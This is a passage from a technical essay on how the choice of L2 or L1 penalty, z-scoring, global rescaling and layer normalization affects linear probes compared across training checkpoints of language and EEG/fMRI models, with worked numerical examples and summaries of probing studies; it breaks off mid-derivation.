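On HateXplain, fixing the penalty reversed a trend. With λ fixed, average accuracy fell as the Qwen 2.5 models grew, from 68.7% at 3 billion parameters to 67.7% at 7 billion and 66.3% at 32 billion. With λ tuned, it rose from 70.9% to 73.0% and 74.0%. Anyone using the default would have concluded that larger models represent hate speech less clearly. Z-scoring had already removed differences in coordinate scale, so something else must have moved the best penalty. A likely cause is that larger models have more coordinates for the same number of labels. This cause cannot distort a training curve, because the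 number of coordinates does not change between checkpoints of one model, but the example shows how far a default penalty can mislead after z-scoring.

The EEG study comes closer to comparing checkpoints, because it probes the same encoder before and after further training of its last block on unlabelled recordings. The score is ROC-AUC, the chance (as a percentage) that the probe ranks a random seizure window above a random window without one. With one fixed recipe for fitting probes to raw activations, further training seemed to improve the BIOT encoder by 9.2 points on recordings from Siena. When the researchers tuned the probes for both versions with equal effort, the gain shrank to 1.7 points. Two heavier training runs gave gains of 21.1 and 21.5 points with the fixed recipe, but only 2.4 and 3.1 with tuned probes. The gains shrank mostly because tuning the probe raised the original encoder's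 score on the Siena recordings from 51.3, close to chance, to 73.6.

Scale probably played a part. BIOT's activations were 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones. All else equal, the best L2 coefficient would differ between the two by a factor of roughly 12 to 120. On one split of the data, the random encoder's lead over the pretrained one fell from 35 points under the fixed recipe to 12 points with tuned probes. But the fixed recipe stopped after ten passes through the data, and tuning changed the learning rate and the stopping time as well as the penalty. These results support tuning probes with equal effort at every checkpoint, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

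### The best penalty can change when scale does not

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the best λ to change more than s² alone would explain. If the best λ only followed s², a researcher could choose κ once and keep it instead of tuning at every checkpoint.

The researchers took checkpoints of Pythia models, projected the final layer's activations onto the top m principal components, and fitted linear probes for the sentiment of film-review sentences. With about 2,000 labelled sentences, the best m was lower for later checkpoints. With much larger labelled sets, accuracy kept improving as m grew, so little or no truncation was needed. With only about 100 labels, the best m was high again, which the researchers attribute to weak alignment between the task and the dominant directions. They found qualitatively similar patterns on nine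 language-understanding datasets and in two model sizes. Adding errors to the training labels lowered the best m.

Keeping only the top m principal components is a coarse version of a ridge penalty, which shrinks each component by degrees instead of keeping or dropping it entirely. Multiplying every activation by c leaves the order of the components the same, so it cannot change the best m. The changes in the best m that Njaradi and colleagues saw must therefore come from the shape of the activation distribution or from where the property lies within it. A penalty adjusted only for scale would not account for them.

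Their theory explains why the amount of training matters. In the model they solve, principal components are estimated from unlabelled data, and a regression on those components is then fitted to a separate labelled set. When unlabelled data is scarce, the estimated components are too noisy to drop any of them safely. With much unlabelled data and few labels, a handful of components captures the structure that the task shares with the data, and dropping the rest removes noise. With many labels, the regression can use all the components.

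This also bears on the assumption behind using raw activations, that high-variance directions are the more useful ones. Choosing m by validation always matched or beat using all the components, so the high-variance directions of these models seem to carry much of what a sentiment probe needs. A ridge penalty on raw activations favors the same directions more gently, because it shrinks the low-variance ones more instead of dropping them. Z-scoring weakens this advantage by putting all coordinates on the same scale. However, the result at 100 labels is a warning that the dominant directions do not always encode the property.

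### What λ does when labels are few

Gao and colleagues also analyse the penalty mathematically. In their model the activations are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the labels depend on one true direction through a logistic function, and the number of examples n and the number of coordinates p grow together at a fixed ratio. They split the fitted weight vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it. For a given strength of signal, test accuracy depends only on the ratio α/σ. The cosine between the fitted and the true direction is

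α / √(α² + σ²),

and two probes fitted to independent samples have a cosine of roughly α²/(α² + σ²) with each other. If α is three times σ, these cosines are 0.95 and 0.90. The coefficient λ changes both lengths, and accuracy can rise and then fall as λ increases.

The analysis assumes equal variance in all directions, which rules out the earlier problem, where a heavy penalty turns the probe towards the mean difference, and leaves only overfitting. Real probes face both problems, and a single λ has to trade one off against the other.

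The theory also predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio n/p. Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and a predictor based on the theory had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with measured accuracy. This is a weak test because each comparison kept p constant, so it could not separate the effect of n/p from the effect of n. Almost any predictor that gives higher values with more data would correlate well.

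### Probes of different complexity

The main objection to tuning is that it replaces one uncontrolled quantity with another, because the probe's flexibility can now vary between checkpoints. If λ is smaller at one checkpoint than at another, the first probe is more flexible, and any gain in accuracy may reflect that flexibility.

The objection assumes that some other quantity would make the comparison fair if it stayed constant. Flexibility has a standard measure for ridge regression, the effective degrees of freedom. It adds up the shares that the penalty leaves to the principal components:

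df(λ) = Σ v/(v + λ)

where v runs over the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix and the loss is an average over examples. With no penalty it equals the number of components with nonzero variance, and it approaches zero as λ grows. For eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 with λ = 1, it is 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5. If all three eigenvalues grow tenfold and λ stays at 1, it is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 = 2.4. So a fixed λ does not keep the probe's complexity fixed either.

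The table compares three rules on the same numbers. The last row redistributes the variance equally among the three directions without changing its total.

| Eigenvalues | Keep λ | Keep λ/s² | Keep degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0.1 | λ = 1, df = 1.5 | λ = 1, df = 1.5 | λ = 1, df = 1.5 |
| 100, 10, 1 | λ = 1, df = 2.4 | λ = 10, df = 1.5 | λ = 10, df = 1.5 |
| 3.7, 3.7, 3.7 | λ = 1, df = 2.4 | λ = 1, df = 2.4 | λ = 3.7, df = 1.5 |

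Keeping λ constant has only simplicity in its favour, and it produces the artefact that all of these methods are meant to remove.

Without using validation labels, keeping λ/s² constant corrects for a change of scale shared by all directions. It fails when variance moves between directions, as in the table's last row and in the effective-rank phases of OLMo-2 and Pythia.

Keeping the effective degrees of freedom constant handles both changes. For ridge regression, this requires no labels, so chance results on a validation set can't affect the penalty. (For a logistic probe, the effective degrees of freedom depend somewhat on the fit, because each example is weighted by how uncertain the probe is about it.) But the same number can suit one checkpoint and not another. Suppose a property lies along the fifth principal component early in training and the fiftieth late in training. A probe limited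 to about ten degrees of freedom will find it early and largely miss it late, although a more flexible probe could read it at both points. The results of Njaradi and colleagues suggest the same problem, since the best number of components differed between checkpoints.

The last candidate is the selection procedure, which uses the same labelled examples, split, range of κ and rule for choosing κ at every checkpoint. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* defends this kind of comparison, arguing that a comparison between two representations is fair when each has the probe that suits it best, and that restricting both to a single configuration can mislead. On this view, the curve shows how well a given procedure can predict the property from a given number of labels, and this quantity has the same meaning at every checkpoint.

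This reply is largely right about accuracy on held-out data. Extra flexibility raises test accuracy only if the extra directions carry information about the labels, and otherwise it makes the probe worse. A rise in the tuned curve therefore reflects a real gain in what a linear probe can learn from that many labels. The critic can still fairly deny that the property has become *easier* to read, because the later probe may need far more directions. The simplest answer is to plot the probe's effective degrees of freedom under the accuracy curve. If accuracy rises while they stay level or fall, the objection fails. If both rise, the researcher can refit the later probe with the earlier probe's degrees of freedom and see how much of the accuracy gain remains.

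### Noise from the selection itself

Choosing λ from a small validation set adds random error. Suppose two penalties give different predictions on 10 of 100 validation examples. If neither is better, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points (√10/100), so the worse of two penalties can easily score higher by chance. Picking the wrong one barely lowers test accuracy where accuracy is flat in λ, but lowers it by several points where accuracy changes steeply. The size of the drop varies between checkpoints, which makes the curve of accuracy across checkpoints jagged.

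In the EEG study, tuning added a lot of noise in one case and removed a large bias in another. For a second encoder, CBraMod, the 95% interval for the effect of further training on one dataset widened from between −0.4 and +0.4 points with the fixed recipe to between −6.7 and +7.3 points after tuning. For BIOT on the Siena recordings, the interval narrowed from between 2.3 and 16.2 points to between 0.1 and 3.3. However, the search covered 30 combinations of settings plus the stopping time, so chance could affect its result much more than it would affect a search over one coefficient.

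Gao and colleagues found a more favourable result for a one-coefficient search. They removed a random 20% of the labelled examples 20 times, chose λ afresh each time, and measured how similar the resulting directions were. The median of the average cosine over layers was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for probes with a fixed penalty, and tuned probes were more stable in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. These figures include the noise from choosing λ, but they overstate stability across independent samples for both methods, because any two reduced sets share most of their examples.

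A researcher can avoid some of the noise by averaging validation scores over several folds, or by choosing the penalty by cross-entropy, which is sensitive to small differences in confidence that don't affect accuracy. Another option is to choose one κ for the whole training run by summing validation scores across all checkpoints. This choice is much steadier, but it can't adapt to changes in the shape of the activations. Comparing the curve from this shared κ with the separately tuned one shows whether adapting matters for the property being probed.

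### Choosing λ without a validation set

Bayesian evidence offers a way to choose λ without giving up any labels for validation. An L2 penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the probe's weights, that is, an assumption before seeing the labels that the weights lie near zero. A larger λ means a narrower prior. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels y, given the activations X, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

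p(y | X, λ) = ∫ p(y | X, w) p(w | λ) dw.

If the prior is too narrow, no allowed weights fit the labels well. If it is too wide, the probe spreads its probability over many patterns of labels and assigns little to the one that occurred. The best λ lies between these extremes, and finding it requires only the fitting data.

For linear regression the integral has an exact solution. If the noise in the labels has variance 1 and the probe has no intercept, the labels follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance K = I + XXᵀ/λ, and the logarithm of the evidence is

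−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ ln det K + constant.

As the prior widens, the first term of the log evidence improves and the second gets worse. Multiplying X by c and λ by c² leaves K unchanged, so maximizing the evidence gives exactly the same probe at either scale. Because λ can vary continuously, grid spacing doesn't affect the result. At the maximum, λ times the sum of squared weights equals the effective degrees of freedom, computed with v as the eigenvalues of XᵀX because the loss is a sum. The data therefore determine the size of the weights and the flexibility of the probe together.

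For classification the integral has no simple solution, so *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* uses an approximation. It uses the evidence to choose the penalty and the number of probe layers separately for each representation. Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. This is reassuring because earlier probing studies had sometimes found random representations to be as good as trained ones. Linear probes with weak penalties overfit and also had lower evidence.

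The same framework allows a separate penalty for every weight. For English part-of-speech tags, the selected penalties formed two groups, and the weights in one group were effectively zero. Separate penalties would also compensate for coordinates growing by different factors, which a single λ cannot do. If coordinate j grows by a factor cⱼ, multiplying its penalty by cⱼ² restores the earlier predictions exactly, without z-scoring. However, this method requires estimating thousands of penalties from one labelled set.

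If the prior or the noise model fits the data poorly, the λ with the highest evidence may predict worse than one chosen by validation. Researchers also need a test set to report accuracy. Choosing λ by evidence is most attractive when labels are scarce, because setting aside a fifth of them for validation hurts most then.

### Probe settings in studies of checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tuned the penalty when probing public Pythia checkpoints. Their prompts pair several entities with one-word tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for one entity's task. They trained a logistic probe to predict the correct answer from the residual stream at the last token. For their main curves, they used a fixed middle layer, chose the penalty by cross-validation within the fitting data, and measured accuracy on separate test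 examples. Across seven checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next. A uniform change in activation scale cannot explain that rise unless the best penalty moved outside the search range.

The paper also shows how other choices can distort a curve. The researchers discarded one of their older sweeps because it had picked the best layer by test accuracy, which inflates the result just as picking λ that way would. They treat their OLMo-2 results as descriptive only, because the code that produced those probes is missing from their release and nobody can check how they chose the layer. In another comparison, they both z-scored the inputs and tuned the penalty, but they had only 20 fitting examples for each of 25 possible answers, so the selected penalty is bound to be noisy.

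Ravulapalli and Chadha study models after pretraining, comparing probes refitted at each checkpoint with a frozen probe, which is fitted once and then applied unchanged. The frozen probe's penalty doesn't change, but activation scale can still affect its predictions. If activations grow by a factor c, the term w·x grows with them while the intercept b stays the same, so the decision boundary moves relative to the data unless b is zero. A refitted probe shows whether the property is linearly readable at a checkpoint, while a frozen one shows whether it is still readable in the same way as before. In this study, the accuracies of the two kinds of probe changed differently.

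Other studies, such as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, each use one value of C throughout and rely on z-scoring to give it the same effect at every checkpoint.

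## The case for z-scoring every feature and keeping one penalty

The researcher z-scores the activations afresh at every checkpoint and fits the probe with the same penalty λ, rather than tuning λ to the activations. If training has multiplied a coordinate by a positive number or shifted it by a constant, z-scoring undoes the change exactly, so the fitting program receives the same numbers as before and returns the same probe.

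Z-scoring can undo a different scale factor for every coordinate, which a single tuned λ cannot do, and it needs no validation labels. Its supporters conclude that once every coordinate has unit variance, one penalty coefficient has the same effect at every checkpoint. They are right about the scale of the coordinates, but the method's most serious weakness is that it does not correct for changes in their correlations.

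### The penalty in raw coordinates

Let m_j and s_j be the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the fitting data. A probe with weights u_j on the z-scored activations has the score

Σ u_j (x_j − m_j)/s_j + b.

Seen as a function of the raw activation, this probe has weights w_j = u_j/s_j, and the means only change the intercept. Since u_j = s_j w_j, the L2 penalty λ Σ u_j² equals

λ Σ s_j² w_j².

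Training a probe on z-scored activations with an ordinary L2 penalty gives the same probe as training on raw activations with a separate penalty for each coordinate, proportional to that coordinate's variance. Z-scoring sets these penalties from the variances alone, while the Bayesian method described earlier estimates thousands of them from labelled examples.

The absolute value of s_j w_j is the standard deviation of what coordinate j adds to the probe's score. A coordinate that typically moves the score by one unit therefore adds a penalty of λ, whether its raw values are in the thousandths or the thousands. On raw activations, a coordinate with values in the thousandths would need a far larger weight to move the score that much than one with values in the thousands, so its penalty would be far larger.

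In the earlier example with two coordinates, uncorrelated within each class, the class means differ by 1 and 4 and the within-class variances are 0.25 and 16. Z-scoring uses standard deviations computed over both classes together, which include the distance between the class means, so the total variances are 0.25 + 1²/4 = 0.5 and 16 + 4²/4 = 20. After z-scoring, the mean differences are 1.41 and 0.89 and the within-class variances are 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 1, the probe scores 86.6% at every scale c, close to the best possible 86.8%. On raw activations, the same λ gave scores from 70% to 87%, depending on c.

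The choice of λ hardly matters in this example either. As λ grows without limit, accuracy falls only to 86.3% on the z-scored activations, versus 70.2% on the raw ones. The heavily penalized probe still points along the difference between the class means, but the coordinates now have similar variances, so that direction is nearly optimal. This example favours z-scoring, since real coordinates are also correlated within classes.

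### Global rescaling keeps the relative sizes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a version of global rescaling, which divides every coordinate by the same number. Their method searches without labels for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. They subtract the mean activation separately for the statements ending in "Yes" and those ending in "No", so that the probe cannot just detect the last word. They then rescale each group by one number based on its average norm. They consider the rescaling less essential than the centring and expect many choices of scale to work. However, their loss has no penalty term, so their results are little evidence about penalized probes.

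With a penalty, global rescaling cancels a common factor just as well as z-scoring does, but it doesn't change the coordinates' relative sizes. The table compares the two methods on the two-coordinate example. Global rescaling here means centring the coordinates and dividing both by their overall RMS. It uses a smaller λ so that both methods start at the same accuracy.

| Change in the activations | Raw, λ = 1 | Global rescaling, λ = 0.01 | Z-scoring, λ = 1 |
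|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Both coordinates shrink tenfold | 70.4% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Both coordinates grow tenfold | 86.8% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| First shrinks tenfold, second doubles | 69.3% | 69.6% | 86.6% |

The best linear classifier scores 86.8% in every row. In the last row, global rescaling fails because the second, less informative coordinate determines almost all of the RMS. Dividing by the RMS leaves the first coordinate so small that the penalty nearly removes it from the probe.

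There is still an argument for global rescaling. Njaradi and colleagues found that sentiment probes with moderate numbers of labels did best when they kept only the high-variance directions, and global rescaling keeps the L2 penalty's bias toward those directions because it preserves the features' relative sizes. Z-scoring removes only part of this bias. It removes the advantage of a coordinate that is large on its own, but if hundreds of coordinates rise and fall together, their shared direction still has a large variance after each is divided by its own standard deviation, and the penalty still favours it.

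### How scale changes the neurons that an L1 penalty selects

Researchers use L1 penalties to find out which neurons (individual coordinates of an activation) carry a property. They count the nonzero weights, and if the count changes over training, they may conclude that the property has spread to more neurons or become concentrated in fewer. On raw activations, a change of scale alone can raise or lower the count.

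Take half the average squared error as the loss and suppose the neurons are uncorrelated. Moving a neuron's weight away from zero at first reduces the loss at a rate equal to the absolute covariance between the neuron and the label, and it raises the penalty at the rate λ. The neuron enters the probe only if the covariance is larger than λ. Larsson and Wallin write the solution with a summed loss, where the threshold applies to n times the covariance. With an averaged loss, the weight of a selected neuron is

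w_j = sign(cov_j) (|cov_j| − λ) / s_j².

Suppose two neurons each have a correlation of 0.3 with a label of unit variance, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. Covariance is correlation times both standard deviations, so their covariances with the label are 0.15 and 0.6. At λ = 0.2 the probe selects only the second neuron. If all activations double, the covariances become 0.3 and 1.2 and the probe selects both, although neither neuron is more predictive of the label than before.

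The same thing happens with more neurons. Suppose 50 uncorrelated neurons each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, and their standard deviations are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. At λ = 0.2, the probe selects 18 of them, rising to 25 when the activations double and 32 when they double again.

After z-scoring, each neuron's covariance with a unit-variance label equals its correlation with that label. In the first example, both neurons enter the probe at every scale when λ = 0.2, and neither does when λ = 0.35. In the second example, none of the 50 neurons enters at λ = 0.2, and all enter at λ = 0.05. When neurons are correlated, the simple threshold no longer applies, because whether a neuron enters depends on what the other selected neurons leave unexplained. Rescaling individual neurons still cannot change the selection.

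The choice of scaling still matters after λ is tuned. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four real datasets, choosing λ by repeated cross-validation, and compared z-scoring with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients under z-scoring all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling.

Larsson and Wallin also show that z-scoring treats rare features unequally under an L1 penalty. A neuron that is on for a share q of the inputs and off for the rest has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). If the label is 0.6 standard deviations higher on average when the neuron is on, their correlation is 0.6√(q(1 − q)), which is 0.30 for q = 0.5 and 0.18 for q = 0.1. If a neuron becomes more selective during training, its correlation with the label can therefore drop below λ = 0.2 even though its effect when active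 has not changed. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would remove this dependence on q, but Larsson and Wallin find that it makes the estimated coefficients noisier. With an L2 penalty, the standard deviation is the right divisor because the penalty then shrinks every such neuron's coefficient by the same proportion.

A neuron that is on for a tenth of the inputs does explain less of the variation in the label, so z-scoring is not really the problem here. But a falling neuron count may still mean that neurons are firing on fewer inputs, rather than that fewer neurons respond to the property.

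### Studies that z-score and fix the penalty

Some researchers comparing layers of a single model also z-score every feature and fix the penalty, as in the two checkpoint studies above. Activation scale changes between layers much as it does between checkpoints.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason most explicitly. The researchers fitted a logistic probe to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to tell short-term from long-term choices. They used C = 0.1 at every layer and z-scored the features using statistics from the fitting examples. They argue that an L2 penalty treats all weights alike while the 2,560 coordinates have different variances, so high-variance coordinates would dominate the penalty. The concern is sound, but these coordinates would dominate the fitted probe rather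 than the penalty, because they need only small weights and so add little to the penalty.

Accuracy rose from about 80% at the first layer to 99.2% at layer 26, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed near 50%. The two classes did not separate visibly along the top two principal components, the first of which accounted for only 2–5% of the variance. A preference for the largest directions would have been little help with this property. (Two components out of 2,560 are a small part of the space, so the property may still lie among the larger directions.)

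Theodoridis and colleagues z-score for a different reason. They worried that unequal variances would make the fitting problem badly conditioned, so that a gradient-based fit would progress quickly along some directions and slowly along others, making layers hard to compare. They computed separate means and standard deviations for each combination of model, layer, visual concept and distance to the object. They also note that z-scoring cannot create or destroy linear separability, because a linear probe with an intercept can reproduce any linear function of the raw activations from the z-scored ones. Any effect on accuracy must come from the penalty or the fitting algorithm.

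*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) has so few labels that tuning would hardly be possible. It probes Llama-3.3-70B for the expertise of its conversation partner, on four levels, using 8,192 coordinates and 56 labelled instances. With so many more coordinates than examples, a linear boundary can almost always separate the fitting data perfectly, so Okamoto and Sarti used a penalty to keep the probe from degenerating. They set C to 0.01 in advance and did not adjust it to the results. With five-fold cross-validation, each held-out fold contains about 11 instances. An accuracy of 50% measured on 11 instances has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so a penalty strength chosen on a set that size would have been close to random.

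Accuracy for the partner's expertise peaked at 79% at layer 8 and fell to near the 25% chance level by layer 40. Because the features were z-scored, changes in activation scale across layers cannot explain the fall. A second probe with the same settings, for the speaker's own expertise, stayed above 60% at every layer, so the penalty was not too heavy to read anything from the late layers. The partner's expertise could still have moved to directions with little variance, which the same penalty suppresses. Refitting at the late layers with a few weaker penalties would test this.

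The same value of C gives different regularization strengths in studies with different numbers of fitting examples, even if all of them z-score. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used C = 0.1 with about 480 fitting examples. When the loss is averaged over examples, this corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.02 on half the sum of squared weights. Okamoto and Sarti used C = 0.01 with about 45 fitting examples per fold, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.2, roughly a hundred times as large.

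### Correlations still change

Z-scoring gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so the total variance always equals the number of coordinates. But correlations between coordinates determine how that total is divided among directions. Training can change these correlations, so a fixed λ can still regularize more strongly at one checkpoint than at another.

Even with z-scored features and a fixed penalty, a probe's effective degrees of freedom depend on how correlated the coordinates are. With 4,096 coordinates and λ = 1, the probe has 2,048 effective degrees of freedom if the coordinates are uncorrelated and about 1 if they all move together. Real layers lie in between. If 100 directions share all the variance equally, the probe has about 98, and if 200 directions share it, about 191. The effective-rank phases in Pythia and OLMo-2 make changes of this size plausible, although Li and colleagues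 computed effective rank from raw covariances, not correlations.

Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, give two formulas that apply directly to z-scored activations. The first concerns the bias from shrinkage in ridge regression. For a true weight vector of a given length, the largest possible squared bias is

(λ / (v_min + λ))²

times the squared length, where v_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. With λ = 1, this is 25% if v_min is 1 and 83% if v_min is 0.1. The second formula concerns noise. Without a penalty, the total variance of the estimated weights is proportional to the sum of 1/v over the eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues have a fixed sum, as they do after z-scoring, this is smallest if they are all equal. For two coordinates with correlation r the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, and the sum of 1/v is 2/(1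 − r²). It rises from 2 to 10.5 as r goes from 0 to 0.9. Stronger correlations thus increase both the bias from a fixed penalty and the overfitting that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

Z-scoring removes differences in scale but keeps the correlations between features, so the penalty is still not neutral. A researcher measuring how readable a property is from all the activations together will still see the score move when the correlations change. A defender of z-scoring can fairly reply that this is a smaller problem than the one it solves, because the scale of a coordinate can change by orders of magnitude without changing what the model computes, whereas a change in correlations is a real change in how the model arranges its information.

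There is little evidence on how large the remaining effect is in practice. The reversed trend that Gao and colleagues found on HateXplain came from models with different numbers of coordinates, so it is weak evidence about checkpoints of one model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) provides a milder case. It used logistic regression as a baseline for classifying transcripts at several levels of access to a model, with z-scored features and C chosen by cross-validation from five powers of ten. With 3,000 examples, cross-validation chose 0.01 in all 32 fits at the two lowest levels, and either 0.01 or 0.1 at the levels that included the model's hidden activations. A single C would have been off by at most one grid step, even though the number of features grew from level to level.

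One check that takes little compute is to fit the whole series of checkpoints three times, with λ at its planned value, ten times smaller, and ten times larger. If all three curves rise at the same checkpoint, the choice of penalty is unlikely to have produced the rise. If the timing of the rise depends on λ, one fixed penalty is not enough.

### Near-constant coordinates and rare extreme values

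Dividing by a very small standard deviation greatly enlarges a coordinate. This makes an informative coordinate with small values easier for the probe to use, but it also amplifies rounding error and other noise. Early in training, a coordinate may barely vary over the probing dataset, and z-scoring then gives it as much influence as any other.

Suppose one coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 carries the label and 1,000 others contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On raw activations with λ = 0.1, the penalty leaves each noise coordinate about 0.1% of its unpenalized contribution, and the probe has about 1.9 effective degrees of freedom. After z-scoring, the same λ hardly restrains the noise. With 200 labelled examples, the probe would use more than 180 of the 199 available degrees of freedom and nearly reproduce the labels it was fitted to. If the noise coordinates start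 to carry real signals later in training, test accuracy rises for two reasons at once, and the curve overstates how suddenly the property appeared.

One remedy is to put a floor under the divisor by replacing s_j with √(s_j² + ε²). Coordinates much larger than ε are z-scored as usual, and coordinates much smaller than ε are effectively divided by ε, as in global rescaling. The floor ε should be a fixed fraction of the activation scale at each checkpoint, because a constant ε would make the result depend on the common factor c again. Any floor can also hide a small coordinate that carries the property, so it helps to report how many coordinates the floor affects.

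Rare extreme values have the opposite effect. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 over 999 examples and reaches 1,000 in one more, as a massive activation can, its standard deviation over all 1,000 examples is about 32. After z-scoring, the coordinate's ordinary variation has a variance of only about 0.001, which has the same effect as making λ a thousand times larger for that variation. If the extreme value doubles by the next checkpoint, this effective penalty quadruples, so z-scoring creates the kind of drift it is meant to remove.

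Leaving out the first token and delimiters, where most massive activations occur, avoids most of the problem. Larsson and Wallin also list robust normalization, which subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). A single extreme value hardly affects the median or the interquartile range. But a neuron that is zero on more than three quarters of the inputs has an interquartile range of zero, so robust normalization would divide by zero without a floor on the range.

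### Estimating the means and standard deviations

Z-scoring estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, often from a small sample, whereas global rescaling estimates one number from all coordinates together. For a Gaussian coordinate, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)), which is 6% with the 480 examples of Rios-Sialer and colleagues and 21% with the 45 that Okamoto and Sarti had in each fit. Since the penalty on a coordinate is proportional to its estimated variance, each of the 8,192 penalties in Okamoto and Sarti's fits was typically off by about a fifth.

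Errors of that size seem tolerable next to the tenfold and hundredfold differences that z-scoring removes, and they are largely harmless if they fall at random on thousands of coordinates. The errors are larger for coordinates with heavy tails. The relative standard error of a variance is roughly √((k − 1)/n), where k is the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute (3 for a Gaussian). With k = 100 and n = 45, the error is about 150%. Estimating means and standard deviations requires no labels, so a researcher with 50 labelled texts can often run thousands of similar unlabelled texts through each checkpoint and use them all for the estimates.

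The mean and standard deviation used to z-score each feature must be computed without the test examples, or the reported accuracy no longer describes performance on unseen data. With cross-validation, this means recomputing them within each fold. They also have to come from the checkpoint being probed. If a researcher reuses the first checkpoint's statistics, the effective penalty drifts with the activation scale, just as it would without z-scoring.

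The rule is different for a frozen probe, because the means and standard deviations are part of the function it computes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore saved them with each probe and reused them on a second dataset, where accuracy at the best layer stayed above 95%. The same applies when testing a frozen probe on later checkpoints. Reusing the old statistics tests whether the original function still works, while computing new ones tests whether the same weights work once every coordinate has been rescaled, so a probe can fail the first test and pass the second.

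Anyone who uses a probe's direction outside the probe, such as to steer the model by adding it to the activations, also has to convert the z-scored weights to raw weights. This means dividing each weight by its feature's standard deviation, which can change the direction a lot.

### Z-scoring and tuning together

A researcher can z-score the features and still tune λ, which can then adapt to the correlations. Z-scoring also simplifies the search because it makes the mean squared activation 1 at every checkpoint. λ then equals the dimensionless κ of the previous section, and the researcher can search the same range of candidates throughout the training run.

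Ye and colleagues applied this combination to many checkpoints. They trained encoders of different sizes on different amounts of fMRI data (scans of brain activity over time), then probed the saved encoders on 12 tasks, such as predicting a person's age or diagnosis. For each encoder, task and run, they computed the means and standard deviations from the fitting data only, then chose the penalty on validation data. They tried nine values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10³ for logistic regression and ten values of λ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁵ for ridge regression, and broke ties in favor of the stronger penalty. They kept all of a person's recordings in the same data split.

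Probe error generally fell during training, though not at every step. Changes in the scale of individual coordinates cannot explain the decline, because z-scoring removes them. If the best λ lay within the range searched, tuning also rules out the explanation that λ suited late checkpoints better than early ones.

The combination still has the drawbacks of tuning, including the need for validation labels. Ye and colleagues also scored their training curves on the same validation data they had used to select the penalty, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The bias probably differs little between checkpoints, since they selected every probe's penalty from the same candidate values, and they used separate test data for their final comparison with other models. But the datasets ranged from 230 to 1,268 people, with a fifth of each used for validation, so on the smallest task they used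 data from about 46 people both to select the penalty and to compute the score.

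## The case for layer normalization before the probe

Z-scoring divides each coordinate by one number for the whole dataset, whereas layer normalization divides each activation vector by its own number. Layer normalization therefore needs no statistics from a sample, and it cancels changes of scale even when they differ between tokens. For example, if activations at full stops grow fivefold during training and all others stay the same, layer normalization removes the change, which neither tuning λ nor rescaling each coordinate across the dataset can do.

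The main argument for layer normalization before the probe is that, in a pre-layer-norm transformer, every block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. The length of the activation therefore barely affects what the next block computes, so supporters conclude that a probe should read the normalized copy too. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls the pre-layer-norm design the current standard and explains that it avoids the exploding gradients that make post-layer-norm models unstable to train.

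Raw scale can also drift for reasons unrelated to the text. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, added trainable scale factors to the weight matrices of language models. Some combinations of these factors can change without affecting the model's output. Norms drifted along these combinations and kept growing until the researchers applied light weight decay. Standard models have fewer such factors, so their drift may be weaker.

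The argument does not carry over to post-layer-norm models such as BERT, because their residual stream is already normalized.

### What a linear probe can absorb

For an activation x with d coordinates, layer normalization computes

Norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x's own coordinates, γ holds a learned gain for each coordinate, β holds a learned shift, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, split this into four operations. Centring is a fixed linear map, and the gain multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number. The shift adds a constant, which a classifier's intercept can supply. A linear probe on raw activations can therefore absorb all three by adjusting its weights and intercept. It cannot absorb the division by σ, because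 σ differs from token to token.

Centring also removes one of the d directions, the average of all coordinates, so a probe on centred activations cannot use it. Most open-weight language models released since 2023, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, skip centring, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). They use RMSNorm, which only divides by the RMS and applies a gain. To match the next block's input in these models, a researcher should also leave out centring.

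The effect of the division on a classifier is easy to see. Without gain and shift, the score is w·(x − μ)/σ + b. Since σ is positive, the decision stays the same if the score is multiplied by σ, which gives

w·(x − μ) + bσ.

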